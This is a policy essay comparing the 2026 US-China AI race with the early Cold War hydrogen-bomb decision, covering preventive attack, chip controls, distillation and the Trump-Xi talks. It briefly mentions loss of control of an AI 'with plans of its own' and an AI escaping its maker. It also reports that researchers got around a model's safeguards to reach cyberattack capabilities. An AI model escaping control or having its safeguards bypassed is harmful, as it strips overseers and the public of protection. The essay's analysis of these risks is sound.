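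The Soviet Union crossed a clear threshold when it exploded a bomb, but by the time a Chinese company matches last winter's American AI model, the Americans have moved on to a newer one. Without a clear threshold, the pressure to hurry continues because there is always another model to build, but the leader has less reason to attack by a certain date. Officials can still create a threshold where none exists. NSC-68 picked 200 bombs as the point of danger, though the Soviet stockpile was growing steadily. AGI could become a similar threshold, as could AI that improves itself without human help. At first, a president's belief in such a threshold would matter more than whether it was real.

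Truman could order a crash program because his government owned the laboratories' work and all the fissionable material. American AI companies had planned to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers before Kimi K3 appeared, so the United States had something like a crash program that the government had not ordered. A government program could still add secrecy or get the companies to pool their chips.

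The number of companies also makes an attack less attractive. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three leading American companies and dozens of Chinese ones. In 1950 General Orvil Anderson thought he could stop the Soviet program by bombing five sites. An attack on Moonshot would not stop its competitors, or get rid of Kimi K3 once people around the world had downloaded copies. It could only damage the data centers that China needed for its next models.

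A government that rushes to build advanced AI may end up with a system it cannot control, with plans of its own. Nobody in 1949 had this worry about the hydrogen bomb. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists loss of control as the third danger of racing, after being overtaken and starting a war. This danger gives even a completely selfish government a reason to go slowly. The opponents of the hydrogen bomb had no argument quite like it, so Oppenheimer and his colleagues had to argue from the danger to humanity and from the hope that the Soviets would hold back.

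*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Root (2026), models the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries grow fastest if they cooperate, but each does better by sabotaging the other, no matter what the other does. Adding "wonder weapons" or the possibility of a preemptive strike makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that build up for both sides, such as misuse or loss of control, but only if both governments believe in those dangers. If only one does, it might sabotage the other's project to protect itself.

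AI's commercial usefulness makes it harder to hold back than the hydrogen bomb. Companies would want to build better AI even if China did not exist, whereas nobody would have built hydrogen bombs without an enemy to use them on. A government that wants to slow AI development must therefore restrain its own industry as well as trust its rival.

### Would either country attack?

In 1945 the Soviet Union could have overrun Western Europe but could not have destroyed an American city. The United States and China can now destroy each other's cities, which is the strongest reason to doubt that either would bomb the other's data centers.

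*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), written for RAND, sets out a framework of variables that raise or lower the pressure for preventive military action, applies it to AGI, and analyzes three scenarios. It concludes that the probability of war is low, but that a country is more likely to attack to preserve its own AGI monopoly than to stop a rival from gaining one.

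The history of the atomic monopoly fits this finding. Some Americans, whose country was ahead, wanted war, while the Soviets, who were behind, spied and built their own bomb. The finding casts some doubt on mutual assured AI malfunction, the idea that countries will sabotage a rival's project before it succeeds. But quiet sabotage is much less risky than war, so the same pattern may not hold.

A country that already has AGI would know what AGI can do, whereas a country trying to stop a rival would have to act on a forecast. The leader might also expect to win more easily. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country would suffer 100 units of harm if its rival overtook it. If the rival could retaliate with nuclear weapons, attacking might bring 90 units of harm, which would be the better choice only if the chance of being overtaken were above 90 percent. If the country believed its AI could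 find and destroy nearly all the rival's missiles first, attacking might bring only 20 units of harm, and the threshold would fall to 20 percent. The decision to attack would therefore depend mostly on whether leaders think AI can disarm a nuclear power.

James Fearon, a political scientist who also wrote for the RAND and Pennsylvania volume, argues that AGI can't overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. A disarming strike or a perfect missile defense would be enormously complicated, and nobody could test either under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or find other ways to deliver a bomb. Even a country with huge economic and military advantages from AGI could not safely invade a rival with nuclear weapons. Fearon worries more that AGI would help small groups make biological or chemical weapons.

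Karl Mueller's chapter explains that this might not be enough, because leaders act on what they believe about a technology. If they fear that a rival will soon be able to disarm them, they may attack even if the fear is mistaken. Orvil Anderson's confidence is an example of a mistaken belief on the attacking side, since the air force could not then support most of the flights in its own war plan. Mueller may be right about what leaders will think AI can do even if Fearon is right about what it can actually do.

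Rendall and colleagues are also doubtful about preventive war, but less so. They note that superintelligence is still theoretical, so policymakers will probably dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not destroy a rival's program, and it is hard to imagine a country starting a nuclear war over something that looks as harmless as a data center. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and a president might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Because AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, both sides might go to war expecting to win.

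The point about science fiction was getting weaker by late 2026, when the American and Chinese presidents were discussing AI's dangers in person. Officials who take superintelligence seriously may be more careful with their own projects, but they also have more reason to fear a rival's.

Taiwan seems the most worrying part of the argument. The island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, China claims it, and Rendall and colleagues think that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war. The American record supports their view, since the Korean War encouraged talk of preventive war far more than the Soviet test did. A narrower AI gap might have little effect on its own but a large one during a fight over Taiwan.

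Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it into doing so. Oppenheimer made a similar argument about the hydrogen bomb in 1949, when Soviet physicists were already studying the weapon. The argument is sound if the claim about China is true, but outsiders may find that claim as hard to check as Oppenheimer found Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb.

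According to Mueller, a country can try to prevent an attack in three ways. It can protect its AI industry so that an attack would fail, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival, for instance by sharing technology or being open about its projects. Threats work best against an open strike, because the victim of sabotage or a cyberattack may not know whom to punish.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes mainly protective measures, rather than an attempt to win the AI race or slow it down. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defenses against a rival's AI-enabled weapons. Frelinger and Mueller argue that a country that can survive losing its lead has less reason to take terrible risks to keep it. Their strategy draws on the developments that steadied the Cold War nuclear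 rivalry, and it resembles the view of Eisenhower's planners in late 1954, who had largely accepted that the Soviets would catch up. It would probably help less against an AI system that escaped from its maker, since it concentrates on rival states.

### What Washington did in 2026

In some ways, American conduct in 2026 resembled that of the monopoly years more than that of 1950. Washington tried to deny China advanced chips, as it had once tried to keep uranium ore from the Soviets. Neither effort fully worked. Axios reported that Chinese companies smuggled in large numbers of restricted Nvidia chips. Washington also loosened some controls as the gap closed. Trump's decision in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China is hard to reconcile with panic about a shrinking lead.

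Officials also accused Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. Federal agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but analysts cited in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* (Osmonbekov, 2026) thought this was not the only explanation for China's progress.

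The distillation accusations recall the alarm over Klaus Fuchs, whose spying was real but explained only part of the Soviets' progress. Distillation may likewise prove real but explain only part of rivals' progress in AI. After Fuchs confessed, however, the Joint Chiefs called for all-out work on the hydrogen bomb, whereas the distillation accusations mainly led to efforts to cut off access to American models.

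The US government also restrained leading American AI companies, and nothing comparable happened in 1950. According to Fortune, it temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models after Amazon researchers got around Fable's safeguards and gained access to Mythos's cyberattack capabilities. It also told OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to selected partners at first. In both cases, officials accepted a delay to an American product because they thought it might be dangerous.

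All this happened before the Chinese model Kimi K3. Fortune wrote that the model might lead to looser controls on American companies or encourage officials who wanted to do as much harm as possible to China's AI industry. Axios described a choice between safety rules that may slow American companies just as China sped up, and looser oversight that might allow the release of something dangerous.

Trump's statements after July were mixed. In September he was still posting "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in "Trump says AI risks can be managed". Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in "Trump warns against robust regulations".

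Trump's condition on guardrails is looser than the Joint Chiefs' position in 1949, which was that the Soviets must not be alone in having a hydrogen bomb. Taken literally, "far behind" would allow a tie or even a small Chinese lead. Trump was talking to reporters, not writing a policy paper, so the remark may not support such a close reading, but nobody around Truman said anything like it about the hydrogen bomb.

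Whether guardrails would leave the country far behind depends on what China would do if the Americans slowed down. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what Chinese companies can do with their own chips, people and data from what they get from the United States through smuggled chips, spying and especially distillation. The second part would shrink if American companies stopped releasing better models to copy, so a six-month American pause might reduce the lead by much less than six months. The hydrogen bomb is a partial precedent, since the American test probably helped the Soviets by showing what was possible. But the Soviets were already working on the weapon, and Chinese companies would also continue with their own resources.

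The clearest difference from 1950 was that the two leaders talked. Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026 and said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. In its account of the meeting, China said that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's "The AI arms race has a new front". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

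This agreement is limited, but Truman's government ordered work on the hydrogen bomb without first seeking any agreement, even though two of the atomic energy commissioners had recommended seeking one.

The Shenzhen promises would be hard to check. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the RAND and Pennsylvania volume that civilian and military AI are often identical, so inspectors would have to look into a country's military and commercial secrets to tell them apart. They propose that leading governments and companies form a kind of cartel. It would require military systems to use separate hardware or carry a verifiable mark. Without some such system, neither president could know whether a human was making the other side's decisions.

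The Associated Press's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) describes the United States and China as racing to develop stronger models while voicing concern about them. No senior American official seems to have publicly called for an attack on Chinese AI, the way Navy Secretary Matthews did when he called for war with the Soviet Union in August 1950.

It may be too early to take much comfort from that. At the beginning of December 2026, Kimi K3 had been out for four and a half months. At the same point after announcing the Soviet test, Truman had ordered work on the hydrogen bomb but was still holding down the defense budget, and Matthews had not yet given his speech. Rearmament and the loudest calls for war came only after North Korea invaded the South.
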